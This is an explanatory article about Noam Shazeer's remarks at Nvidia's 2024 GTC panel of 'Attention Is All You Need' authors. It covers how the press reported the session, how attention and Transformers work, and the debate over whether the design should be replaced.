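# Noam Shazeer at Nvidia's 2024 panel of Transformer authors

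## The panel of March 2024 and how it was reported

On 20 March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, interviewed seven of the eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" at Google in 2017. The paper introduced the Transformer, the design of neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers) used by ChatGPT and most other AI systems for text. The interview, titled "Transforming AI", took place at the San Jose Convention Center in California during GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. According to VentureBeat, the authors had never gathered as a group before.

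By then all seven of them had left Google. Noam Shazeer ran Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Aidan Gomez ran Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Ashish Vaswani ran Essential AI, a start-up developing models to automate office tasks, and Jakob Uszkoreit ran Inceptive, which uses neural networks to design RNA molecules for medicine. Llion Jones was chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, and Illia Polosukhin had co-founded the blockchain company NEAR Protocol. Lukasz Kaiser, a researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the only one working for a company he had not helped found.

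The eighth author, Niki Parmar, who had founded Essential AI with Vaswani, was absent. Nvidia had advertised all eight. Caulfield listed Parmar among the speakers in *NVIDIA GTC 2024*, an advance notice on the company's blog, and Nvidia again promised "the eight authors" in a second notice, for universities. VentureBeat reported that Parmar was "unable to attend" but gave no reason. The description on the session's page, Nvidia's *Transforming AI* (2024), still includes Parmar's name, although the page's list of speakers has job titles for only seven authors and Huang.

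The room was full. SiliconANGLE's *At GTC, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang kicks off the next era* (2024) reported that the organisers had to cap the session at 1,800 people, which is a limit rather than an attendance count. By Nvidia's figures, 19,000 people attended the conference in person, so the session had room for fewer than one in ten of them.

Shazeer, born in Philadelphia in 1976, came across Google at a job fair in 1999 while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he assumed it was already a huge company and saw no point in joining, but sent in a résumé on a whim a year later. He worked there from 2000 to 2009 and again from 2012 to 2021. ServeTheHome (2025), a computer hardware news site, credits him with improving the spelling checks in Google Search. *AI Transformed*, a profile from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits him with developing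 multi-head attention, a central part of the Transformer. He later built a chatbot that Google refused to release, and in 2021 he left and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, another Google engineer. Six months before the panel, Shazeer and Wang (2023), in *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, discussed AI friends as the first use for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

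### Tokens, attention and the Transformer

One short sentence is enough to explain the terms that the speakers used: *The dog slept because it was tired.*

A language model processes this sentence as a sequence of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. The sentence would have about eight tokens, for its seven words and the full stop, though a rarer word such as "somnolent" might take two or three. Given *The dog slept because it was*, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability is fairly high for "tired", lower for "cold" and close to zero for "Tuesday". To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

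The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. These start out random, so "Tuesday" is about as likely as "tired". Training runs the model over a huge amount of text and uses gradient descent to repeatedly shift each parameter a small step in the direction that makes the true next token more probable. The panelists discussed models with hundreds of billions of parameters, up to a trillion.

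More parameters usually mean more computation, since the plain design uses every parameter for every token. But Shazeer (2025), in slides for a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips, lists a design from 2016, the mixture of experts, with the notes "More Parameters" and "Not more computation". This design sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so most of the parameters are unused at any one moment.

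Before 2017, the usual design for language was the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads one word at a time. It reads "The" and stores a list of numbers as a running summary, then reads "dog" and updates the summary, and continues this way through the sentence. By the time it reaches "it", the information it kept about "dog" has been through updates for two more words. This hardly matters within a sentence, but it matters a great deal over twenty pages. RNNs are also slow to run on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, because a GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of multiplications at the same time, and an RNN cannot begin step five until step four has finished.

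Attention lets a model weigh how much each part of its input matters to every other part. When the model reaches "it" in "The dog slept because it was tired", it computes a score for every token so far and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies the list of numbers representing each token by that token's weight and adds up the results. Suppose "dog" gets a weight of 0.7, "slept" gets 0.1, and "The", "because" and "it" share the remaining 0.2. The new list of numbers for "it" then comes mostly from "dog". The calculation is the same whether "dog" is three tokens back or three hundred. Multi-head attention, Shazeer's contribution, runs this calculation several times in parallel with different weights, so that one set can link "it" to "dog" while another links "tired" to "slept".

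Researchers had used attention before 2017, as an addition to RNNs. The Transformer replaces the RNN with a stack of layers, each made of attention and a simpler network that processes every token separately. During training, the chip can process all the tokens in a passage at once instead of one after another. The model still generates new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the one chosen before it.

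### What the press took from the panel

The fullest written record of the session, a Chinese transcript, attributes six answers to Shazeer. VentureBeat's story from the same day used none of them and mentions him only once, first in its list of speakers. The story is about Gomez, who said on stage that the world needed something better than the Transformer, and it includes one supporting quotation from Jones. That choice is hard to fault, since inventors who want their famous invention replaced make a better headline than anything else from the session. A good part of the story comes from a conversation the reporter had with Gomez afterwards. The text separates those remarks from the panel, but a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

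SiliconANGLE covered the panel in one item of a weekly roundup, which also featured only Gomez. It wrote that Gomez suggested the design may already be reaching its limits, but the quotation that follows does not support this. In it, he hopes that something better will come along. The same roundup includes a remark that nobody needs a model with 70 billion parameters to add 2 and 2. Almost the same example came up on the panel, with a trillion parameters, but SiliconANGLE did not connect the two, and they may be independent.

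Of these English accounts, only the report on Nvidia's own blog quotes Shazeer, who compared the RNN to the steam engine and the Transformer to internal combustion. Nvidia hosted the panel and sells the chips on which all seven speakers' work depends, and its report reflects that interest. It calls the session the "most wildly popular" of more than 900, and it ends with Huang handing each author a framed cover plate from an Nvidia supercomputer, signed "You transformed the world." There is little reason to doubt the quotations, which anyone can check against the recording Nvidia put online, but there is more reason to question their selection and order. Huang's line about not missing the next ten years comes near the end of the blog report, where it reads like a reply to the authors' hopes for new designs. In the Chinese transcript, it is in his opening speech, before any of them had spoken.

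Nvidia's report doesn't make clear who held which views on computation. It describes adaptive computation, which means spending more computation on hard problems and less on easy ones, as something "the researchers" look forward to, and it credits "the group" with agreeing that 2 plus 2 is a job for a calculator. In the transcript, Shazeer agrees about the calculator, then argues that current models are too cheap and too small. Nvidia left out this argument, probably because the writer wanted one tidy point per topic. Commercial interest can hardly be the reason, since a well-known researcher calling for bigger models while thanking Nvidia for making computation so cheap is good advertising for a chip maker.

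The trade story *From AI transformers to computer-based reasoning to rethinking drug design*, in Medical Design Sourcing, took a medical angle, and Drug Discovery Trends ran the same opening text. The angle had some basis in the session, where Uszkoreit talked about designing RNA and Huang discussed new drugs with some enthusiasm. But it draws attention away from Shazeer, who had no company in that field.

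Other accounts give less detail. Geeky Gadgets published a summary that names none of the seven authors and quotes nobody. Much of it retells Huang's opening speech, and it lists "character AI" alongside "programmable money" as a field in which start-ups are working, apparently mistaking the name of Shazeer's firm for a type of technology. The Center for Digital Strategies' *Top Takeaways from NVIDIA 2024 GTC AI Conference* (2024), by a group from Dartmouth's business school, is more interesting. It credits the paper's authors, without saying which, with the insight that producing one more piece of text now costs nothing. This may well echo Shazeer's remark about cheap models. If so, it leaves out his point, which was that the low price is a reason to spend more.

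### The Tencent transcript

Nvidia's session page has the 53-minute video but no transcript, so the written source for nearly everything Shazeer said beyond the engine comparison is a Chinese text from Tencent Technology, Tencent's technology news desk. Another Chinese outlet, Shenchao, edited that text, and BlockTempo, a Taiwanese blockchain news site, republished it. Before readers saw it, a person or program had to transcribe the English, translate it and cut it, and each step visibly changed the text.

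The page begins with four highlights, none of which names a speaker. One, which the transcript attributes to Polosukhin, is the 2 plus 2 example with the call for adaptive computation. The next is Shazeer's remark that models are too cheap and still too small. Someone who reads only the highlights will probably take both as the view of the whole panel, although they come from two people and support different approaches.

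The underlying transcript matches the English quotations well where they exist. It gives the right speaker and the right sense for Gomez's wish for a successor, Jones's story of taking pieces out of the model and seeing it improve, Jones's warning that a new design must be obviously better, Uszkoreit's point about matching effort to difficulty, and Shazeer's remark about engines. Outside those passages, Shazeer's 2025 slides offer some support. In them he describes himself as "hooked" on language modelling in 2015 and calls it the "Best Problem Ever", and in the transcript he says much the same about that year.

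The transcript's most frequent error is attributing lines to the wrong speaker. When Huang asks whether the company has built a large laboratory, the answer, about robots and people in lab coats in Palo Alto and about mRNA vaccines, appears under Gomez's name. Gomez's company sells language models, and the answer fits Uszkoreit's Inceptive instead. Just before it, a long speech under Jones's name moves from the choice of the word "Transformer" to "biological software" that turns into RNA inside a cell, which also sounds like Uszkoreit. The transcript also omits some lines. According to Nvidia's report, Polosukhin joked after Shazeer's comparison of engines that everyone was now waiting for fusion, but the transcript doesn't include the joke.

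Shazeer's six answers vary a good deal in quality, and the last two are too unreliable to support much. The first, on the origins of the paper, is supported by both the English quotation and the slides. The second, on gradient descent and the shape of models, is repetitive in a way that looks like raw speech, but its general meaning is clear. The third, on the name of the paper's invention, includes "Yaakov" among the candidates, presumably a mishearing of Jakob, Uszkoreit's first name. In the fifth, on why he founded Character.AI, he imagines himself as a patient and speaks of tens of billions of people with tasks to do, several times the population of the Earth. The sixth is a single sentence about data, in which the translator used the Chinese word for a crypto coin where Shazeer must have meant the tokens of a language model.

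The fourth answer contains the remark on cheap and small models, along with some errors. It begins with the statement that "GPP", which is expanded in the transcript as "global public products", already uses a calculator. Shazeer almost certainly said GPT, the name of OpenAI's models. The price given for a single operation, one multiplication or addition by a chip, is an obvious misprint. The argument is still coherent, and it includes specific figures that a confused translator would be unlikely to make up, among them a price of about a dollar for a million tokens and a comparison with the cost of a paperback. The answer probably conveys what Shazeer meant, but an English sentence translated from the Chinese is a paraphrase of his words, even in quotation marks.

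## How Shazeer explained the origins of the Transformer

Huang began by asking what problem had led the group to the Transformer. Shazeer answered after Polosukhin and Uszkoreit. In the Chinese text that BlockTempo republished, he says that around 2015 he and his colleagues began to notice that language models became more capable as they grew. He says the model had only the simple task of predicting the next token, yet it could do a million different things, and he wanted to make it bigger. But he found RNNs frustrating to work with. Then he happened to overhear colleagues talking about replacing them with attention or with convolutions, which combine each token with a few of its neighbours. He thought it was a great idea and joined them.

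Shazeer finished by comparing RNNs to steam engines and Transformers to internal combustion. He said, in the English quoted by NVIDIA, that "we could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine", but it would have been "a pain", and "things went way, way better with internal combustion." Polosukhin added, "Now we're just waiting for the fusion." Shazeer's comparison suggests that RNNs would have worked too, but with much more trouble.

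He had praised next-token prediction in similar terms before. In *AI Transformed*, an interview with DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch, while he still worked at Google, he called it "the perfect research problem" because it is simple to define, has a huge amount of training data, and is "AI-complete", meaning that a program that did it perfectly could do almost anything else. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for example, a model has to multiply. He also told The Batch that a picture may be worth a thousand words but takes up a million times as much data as one word, which makes language a thousand times denser in information.

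In *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) again showed slides from 2018 that illustrate what he meant by models growing more capable. Two Transformers trained on Wikipedia each wrote an article about Abraham Lincoln without having seen the real one. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The model with 5 billion gave the correct years for Lincoln's birth and death and mentioned the presidency and the assassination, but it called him the 19th president instead of the 16th and gave his birthplace as Newark. Shazeer labelled the samples "mildly cherry-picked".

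It is harder to confirm that he saw this as early as 2015, because the only evidence is his own account. When The Batch asked him where ever larger models would lead, he cited OpenAI's papers, in which quality showed no sign of levelling off, and did not mention having noticed this earlier himself. He was certainly working on the problem by February 2016, when he and four colleagues published a paper on the limits of language modelling. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) wrote that "as expected, bigger models are better", so by then they expected the pattern.

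Shazeer's story of the overheard conversation also varies a little. He told The Batch that the colleagues were "in the hallway" and that he answered "Heck yeah!" In No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), a podcast interview, he placed them in the next cubicle and credited the idea to someone whose name appears in the rough transcript as "yakka", almost certainly Jakob Uszkoreit. The more interesting difference is that in both earlier versions the colleagues proposed attention alone, while in the panel version they were also considering convolutions. The panel version is probably more accurate, because Jones and Vaswani both said on stage that the team had tried convolutions and then dropped them.

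### Why the Transformer trains faster

On stage, Shazeer didn't explain why RNNs were so troublesome, but an example shows the problem. Suppose a training text has 1,000 tokens and a model represents each token as a list of 512 numbers, the size Vaswani and colleagues used for their smaller model.

At each step, a recurrent neural network (RNN) multiplies its running summary by a 512-by-512 grid of parameters. That takes 262,144 multiplications, a trivial amount for a GPU, and 1,000 steps take about 262 million. But each step has to wait for the one before, so the GPU runs them one at a time with most of its circuits idle, and adding a second GPU would not make this faster.

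With attention, the chip stacks the 1,000 lists into a table and scores every token against every other in one matrix multiplication, which multiplies each row of one table by each column of another and adds up the results. Each of the million scores takes 512 multiplications, or 512 million in all. No score depends on any other, so the chip can work on as many at once as it has circuits for. A second matrix multiplication then applies the weights. To keep the model from using later tokens to make a prediction, the program sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Since the whole training text already exists, the model can make predictions at all 1,000 positions in a single pass. The number of steps that must run in sequence depends on the number of layers (six in each half of the 2017 model), not on the length of the text.

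Attention does about twice as much arithmetic as the RNN here but still finishes much sooner. Its arithmetic grows with the square of the length, so for a 30-token sentence it does only about a seventeenth as much as the RNN. Translation systems mostly handle single sentences, so in 2017 the team benefited from both less arithmetic and greater speed.

Shazeer gave The Batch a second reason, which is that modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. When a chip multiplies one list of numbers by a grid of parameters, he said, it spends 99 percent of the time reading the grid from memory. An RNN processing a single text has to read the grid again at every step, while a Transformer can read it once and apply it to every token in a 1,000-token text. Engineers could make an RNN more efficient by training it on many texts at once, but the intermediate results then filled the memory,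 which limited both the size of the model and the length of the texts.

In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview, Shazeer told the podcaster Patel that multiplying two square tables with N rows each takes about N³ operations on about N² numbers. When N is 1,000, the chip does a billion multiplications on only two million numbers fetched from memory.

### Gradient descent and the shape of the hardware

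Vaswani said he had learned as a graduate student in machine translation not to bother with complicated rules of language, because gradient descent was a better teacher than he was. He added that he had learned from Shazeer that matrix multiplication was a good idea. Shazeer agreed in his second answer on the panel, saying that each time people add a pile of rules to a system, gradient descent eventually learns those rules better than they do.

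The 2017 model learned to translate from 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, without hand-written grammar rules. Someone writing a translator by hand would need a rule that sends the German verb to the end of a subordinate clause, along with many exceptions. In its appendix, "Attention Is All You Need" shows two attention heads (a head is one of the attention calculations that run in parallel) that seem to have learned to link the word "its" to the noun it stands for. Nobody programmed that link, though Vaswani and colleagues chose which examples to show.

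The paper also contains a small exception, which Shazeer himself proposed. Attention takes no account of word order, so the model needs extra numbers that mark each token's position. Shazeer suggested computing them from a fixed formula of sine and cosine waves. When the team let gradient descent learn the numbers instead, the model's translations scored 25.7 BLEU, against 25.8 with the formula. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones on a scale of 0 to 100, and a difference of 0.1 is practically a tie. The team kept the formula because it might work on longer texts than the model had seen in training.

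The rest of the answer is the most garbled passage in his part of the transcript. He says that "we" are building AI models shaped like a GPU, then that they are now building models shaped like a supercomputer, then that the supercomputer is the model. His Hot Chips slides make it fairly clear what he had in mind. (He gave that talk as a Google employee, having returned in 2024. He left again for OpenAI in June 2026, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).)

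In the slides' timeline, both the mixture of experts of 2016 and the Transformer of 2017 are marked "Runs at MatMul Speed", meaning the speed of matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. That is probably what he meant by a model shaped like a GPU. The entry for 2018 is about supercomputers, and the slides from that year include the arithmetic behind it. Training a model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens in one day takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single Google chip, rented at $1.35 an hour, could supply. A model a hundred times larger needs more operations per token and more tokens, so the computation rises with the square of the size. Training 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, even over a week, takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times as much, and the next slide reads "So build a supercomputer".

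A model of that size doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to split it across several. Shazeer describes software called Mesh-TensorFlow, which treats the machine as a grid of processors and slices the model's tables to match, so the divided model has the shape of the supercomputer in a fairly literal sense. Every processor runs the same program on its own slice. Suppose one layer expands each token's 512 numbers to 2,048 and then shrinks them back to 512. With two chips, each can hold the parameters for 1,024 of the 2,048 and do half the work, and then the chips add their partial results.

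According to ServeTheHome's *Thank You For the Supercomputers* (2025), Shazeer said at the talk that training on 32 GPUs was a big deal in 2015 and that Google built machines dedicated to AI in 2018. Before that, Google's engineers often ran their training on a thousand ordinary processors, which slowed down whenever they had other work, such as crawling the web.

"It feels like the algorithms are following the hardware," Shazeer told Patel. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, partly disagreed in the same interview. He pointed out that neither ordinary processors nor the GPUs of the time had been especially well suited to neural networks, and that Google had designed its own chips around the arithmetic those networks need. Shazeer seems to accept this, since he then said that people have to design chips and algorithms together. His remark on the panel leaves out the influence of algorithms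 on chip design.

### What the other authors remembered

Polosukhin wanted a model that could quickly read the piles of documents in search results, and RNNs were too slow. Uszkoreit said Google was producing training data faster than it could train the most advanced designs, so simpler networks, which looked only at short runs of words, usually beat RNNs because they trained faster. When Huang asked again what problem they were solving, Kaiser just said machine translation.

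All four except Kaiser complained about speed. Polosukhin was concerned with how long a user waits for an answer, and Uszkoreit and Shazeer with training. The Transformer helps less with Polosukhin's problem, because it can read a document all at once but still has to write its answer one token at a time. Shazeer was the only one of the four to start from language modelling, and the paper fits Kaiser's answer better than his. Its experiments are on translation, except for one on parsing the grammar of English sentences, and none test the prediction of ordinary text.

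"Attention Is All You Need" supports Shazeer's account of who did what, but gives him a larger part. According to a note on its first page, all eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. The note credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace RNNs with self-attention (attention among the parts of a single text), and Vaswani and Polosukhin with designing and building the first models. So Shazeer did join a project that others had begun. But the note also credits him with multi-head attention, the position formula and "scaled dot-product attention", and calls him "the other person involved in nearly every detail", alongside Vaswani. He mentioned none of these contributions in his answers on the panel.

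Scaled dot-product attention scores one token against another by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the list's length. In the 2017 model each head used lists of 64 numbers, so it divided by 8. Without the division, typical scores would be around 8. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, a token with a score of 8 would get about 3,000 times the weight of a token with a score of 0. Small changes to the parameters would then barely change the weights, and gradient descent would have only small gradients to learn from. After the division the scores are 1 and 0, and the ratio is 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues preferred this rule to the main alternative partly because it runs as matrix multiplication, which sounds like Shazeer's influence. They also tested multi-head attention with different numbers of heads.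 The model scored 24.9 with one head, 25.8 with the standard eight, and 25.4 with 32.

### The results, and the missing convolutions

The engine comparison can be roughly quantified using the main results. The team estimated the training figures from training time and chip speed.

| Model | Design | English to German (BLEU) | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's earlier system | RNN | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
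| ConvS2S | convolutions | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Shazeer's mixture of experts | RNN with experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base Transformer beat Shazeer's earlier model with about a sixth of the computation. It trained in 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The big Transformer trained for three and a half days on the same machine. It used about as many operations as GNMT and scored 3.8 points higher. That is a large gain, but the RNNs still translated respectably well, as Shazeer roughly granted when he said that steam would have done the job.

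On French translation, the base model scored 38.1, below every older system in the comparison. The paper gives two scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and results table and 41.0 in the text. Either would beat every earlier single model, but only 41.8 would beat the 41.29 scored by the best ensemble, a group of models working together.

Jones, who came up with the title, explained its origin. While the team was looking for a title, they had begun "throwing bits of the model away", as NVIDIA quotes him. They expected the results to suffer, but the model improved. In BlockTempo's transcript, he adds that dropping all the convolutions helped a great deal, so attention seemed to be all they needed.

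"Attention Is All You Need" has a table of model variants, but it doesn't include Jones's experiment. The team varied the number of heads and layers, the widths, the position encodings and two settings that limit overfitting. No row adds or removes a convolution, and every variant that cuts the model down gets a lower translation score. Using two layers instead of six lowers the score from 25.8 to 23.7. These results don't contradict Jones, because the table starts from the finished design, after the team had removed the parts that didn't help. The closest thing to a convolution in that design is the simple network in each layer. Vaswani and colleagues say it could also be described as two convolutions with a window of one token, but a window that narrow doesn't combine a token with its neighbours. Vaswani gave Huang a similar account to Jones's, saying the team began with a bare framework,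 added convolutions and later removed them, but the paper gives no figures for how much that helped.

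## Whether the Transformer should be replaced

Huang asked which changes to the design since 2017 had mattered most. According to BlockTempo's transcript, Gomez answered that people had done a great deal to make the models run faster, but that he was uneasy about how closely they still resembled the original. He said that "the world needs something better than Transformers" and that he thought everyone on stage hoped for a successor, then asked each of the others what would come next.

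After the panel, he told VentureBeat that he had wanted a replacement since the day after the team submitted the paper, and that "it would be really sad" if the Transformer were the best anyone could do. He said a design ten times better would give everyone access to models ten times better. He complained that Transformers waste memory, that long texts become too expensive to process, and that the models may have far more parameters than necessary.

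### What long texts cost

Because plain attention compares every token with every other, a text a thousand times longer needs a million times as many comparisons. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which halves the number of comparisons, but that number still grows with the square of the text's length.

To avoid repeating work, the program also keeps some lists of numbers in memory for each token so that later tokens can attend to it. Shazeer told Patel in 2025 that this could take from a kilobyte to a megabyte per token, and Dean suggested about 10 kilobytes.

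| Length of text | Pairs of tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 megabytes |
| 1 million tokens | 1 trillion | 10 gigabytes |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10²⁴ | 10 petabytes |

Dean would like a model that can attend to the whole internet, or to all of a user's emails and photos. He said that plain attention barely manages millions of tokens and cannot reach trillions.

The complaint is much weaker for short texts. Suppose a layer is built like those in the 2017 Transformer, but with 10,000 numbers for each token instead of 512. Its parameters require about 1.2 billion multiplications per token, however long the text is. Attention adds about 20,000 multiplications for each earlier token, so it requires fewer than the rest of the layer until the text reaches about 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. At a million tokens, it requires about 17 times as many as the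 rest. Gomez's point therefore matters a lot for a program that reads a company's entire code, but hardly at all for one that answers a two-line question.

Shazeer suggested that a model could "share weights much more often", and that this and other compression might shrink models by a factor of ten. Suppose a model has 100 layers with a billion weights, or parameters, each. If every ten neighbouring layers shared the same billion, the model would store 10 billion weights instead of 100 billion. This would save memory but not arithmetic, because each token would still pass through 100 layers.

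It is less clear whether such a model would be as good. Shazeer told Patel that parameters store facts efficiently, and that a model can probably memorise about one fact per parameter. If that is roughly right, the smaller model could memorise a tenth as many facts. Gomez might reply that a model can look facts up, but it would then have to read them as text, and by Shazeer's figures each token it reads takes up at least a kilobyte of memory.

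### Whether the industry is stuck

Jones replied to Gomez that a slightly better design won't get a whole industry to switch. A successor has to be "clearly, obviously better", he said, and until one appears, everyone stays with the original, even though it is "probably technically" not the most powerful design available. Gomez agreed when he spoke to VentureBeat, and added that a new design also has to excite people.

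Shazeer and Dean described to Patel, from inside Google, some of the difficulties of switching, which Jones hadn't spelled out on stage. Researchers test improvements separately on small models and then combine them in a large one. Shazeer said that about half the time the improvements don't work well together. He also said that added complexity slows a system down and brings more risk, and that a lab can run its largest experiments only once. If a new design looked 5 percent better in small tests, a lab would have to rewrite software that its engineers have tuned for attention, and then risk its biggest training run on the small tests being right. Most managers would reasonably turn that down.

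When Patel asked what would happen if Shazeer found a better architecture, Dean pointed to distillation, in which engineers train one model to imitate another. The new model can have a different design, so a lab that switches architectures doesn't lose everything its old model has learned.

The Transformer's history fits Jones's argument quite well. It beat Shazeer's earlier translation model with about a sixth of the computation, which was a clear improvement. But the argument is hard to test, because anyone can explain a rival's failure by saying that it wasn't better by a wide enough margin. Evidence that the industry is stuck on the wrong design would be a rival that performs better at full scale but that the large labs still ignore. Jones named no such rival on the panel.

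Jones has since put more of the blame on how researchers work. In October 2025 VentureBeat reported a talk in which he said he was "absolutely sick" of Transformers. He argued that even researchers on a million dollars a year feel pressure to prove their worth with safe projects, and he called for more exploration and more open sharing of results. In the description of a podcast he joined that November, copied on the site VoiceRank, the problem is called "success capture", meaning that Transformers work so well that everyone makes small changes to them. But Jones told the Japanese banking group MUFG that he hadn't "suddenly become anti-Transformer". He said Transformers still had enormous value, particularly for writing software, but that a breakthrough would reach the same goals far more efficiently. Jones has an interest here because his company, Sakana AI, is looking for that breakthrough.

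### Editing and reasoning

Kaiser wanted something different from Gomez. In BlockTempo's transcript, he says the team failed at its original aim of modeling how a text develops. People write a draft, then go back and change things, and a model that worked this way could take a person's feedback as it wrote. An ordinary language model that has written *The dog slept because it was* can't go back and change "slept" to "barked" if "hungry" would make a better ending. Kaiser pointed to diffusion models, best known for making images, which start with random noise and improve the whole picture over many passes. For text, such a model might start with eight blanks, fill in the most probable words first, and use those to choose or correct the others.

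There is some reason to doubt that Kaiser said this. Earlier in the session he had told Huang that the problem they were solving was machine translation, and the transcript misattributes other remarks. The two answers are compatible if the team had hoped to translate by editing. The 2017 paper describes a model that writes one token after another, so if the team did have that hope, they had abandoned it by then.

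Huang later passed on a question about what new model technology would come next. "The next step is reasoning," Uszkoreit said, in translation, adding that engineers were still doing much of that work by hand. Kaiser agreed and said that reasoning would come from data. This forecast has held up well, as labs have since trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, without giving up the Transformer.

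Critics see those written steps as a sign of weakness. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites work from Google DeepMind on the Transformer's difficulty in tracking things that change. It compares a model's written reasoning to leafing through old notes. If a ball is under one of three cups and a text describes 500 swaps, a person following along only needs to remember where the ball is now. An RNN can do the same, because it updates its summary at every step. A Transformer has the full list of swaps instead of a summary, and a fixed number of layers in which to work through it. If the list is too long for those layers, the model has to write down the ball's position as it goes. This is probably the best technical argument for a new design, because a faster chip would not remove the limit.

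### Rival designs since the panel

None of the seven argued on stage for keeping the Transformer forever. Vaswani came closest when he said, before Gomez raised the matter, that general designs that can grow will win in the long run. The evidence so far mostly supports his view. In June 2026, Huxiu wrote that nearly all mainstream models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, rest on the Transformer.

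The most widely adopted change to the Transformer is the mixture of experts, which Shazeer helped invent. It replaces the simple network in each layer with a set of experts. Dean told Patel that Gemini 1.5 Pro works this way. So does DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. These models are still Transformers because they keep attention.

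Mixture of experts also does little to address Gomez's complaint about memory. Shazeer told Patel that people wrongly imagine that a chip can skip the experts a token doesn't use. A server handles many requests together. If it processes 1,000 tokens at once and sends each to two of 100 experts, every expert gets about 20 tokens, and the chip has to read all 100 experts from memory.

State-space models are a more serious challenge, because they don't use attention. Like an RNN, they keep a running summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. They avoid the RNN's slow training by keeping the update simple. If one step multiplies the summary by 2 and adds 3, and the next multiplies by 5 and adds 1, the two together multiply by 10 and add 16. A chip can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results, and so finish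 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published the best-known design, Mamba, in December 2023, three months before the panel. Their version with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size on language tests. But because the summary has a fixed size, it has to drop some information, which may include a phone number that the user asks about 300 pages later.

Several companies have therefore built hybrids, which use a few attention layers to look up exact details and layers that need less memory and computation for the rest. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has one attention layer for every three layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text. Moonshot reported that this cut the memory needed for long texts by up to 75 percent, as expected from the ratio, and made writing up to six times faster at a million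 tokens. But the model had 48 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of the time.

Another Chinese company, MiniMax, tried a hybrid at full scale and then abandoned it. Its model of January 2025 had 456 billion parameters and used ordinary attention in only one layer out of eight. MiniMax kept that design for M1, a reasoning model released in June 2025, but M2, released that October, used ordinary attention in every layer. MiniMax's engineers said that the hybrid had done as well on standard tests but was worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also said that the software for kinds of attention that need less computation was less mature.

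MiniMax's case is the most useful one for judging Jones's argument, and it supports only half of it. The immature software is the kind of obstacle to switching that he had in mind. But MiniMax had already done much of the work of switching when it built the first model, and it went back to the Transformer at least partly on merit, because the older design was better at reasoning.

In May 2025, Google showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental text model that uses diffusion, the approach Kaiser preferred. It wrote 1,479 tokens a second, far faster than ordinary models of the time. By Google's figures, it slightly outscored Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, on one coding test (30.9 percent to 28.5), but was well behind on graduate-level science questions (40.4 percent to 56.5). Diffusion changes how a model writes but not necessarily its architecture, and most diffusion models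 for text still contain a Transformer. Such a model could therefore give Kaiser the editing he wanted without being the successor to the Transformer that Gomez was waiting for.

Gomez may also have overstated how little had changed. Dean told Patel that better algorithms, including "major changes in the model architecture", had improved each generation of models at least as much as better hardware and larger scale had. Companies publish few of those changes, so outsiders may see less difference than there is. But the models Dean described still use attention, and Gomez was asking for a new design to replace the Transformer.

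### Where Shazeer stands

Shazeer never answered Gomez's question directly. In BlockTempo's transcript, he speaks after Jones, Uszkoreit, Polosukhin, Gomez and Kaiser. He takes up Huang's remark about calculators, then discusses the size and price of current models without mentioning a new design. When Huang passed on the question about new model technology, Shazeer talked about data. This is weak evidence of what he thought, since the conversation had moved on and the transcript leaves things out.

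Gomez had already spoken for Shazeer when he said "all of us here" hoped for a successor to the Transformer. He was more careful with VentureBeat afterwards. He said his co-authors would probably agree with him but differed on when a successor would come, and "maybe convictions vary if it will happen". He didn't say who might doubt it.

Shazeer's conversation with Patel eleven months later is more informative. He acknowledged the problem with long texts and said that people were working on storing less for each token, choosing which tokens to keep, and finding better ways to reach the stored information. These are all ways to fix attention. When Dean described a less regular kind of model, whose parts different teams could train separately and then join, Shazeer said, "That would be so nice," but warned that starting from scratch makes it easier to compare experiments. By the end of the exchange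 he said, "let's figure it out and do that next."

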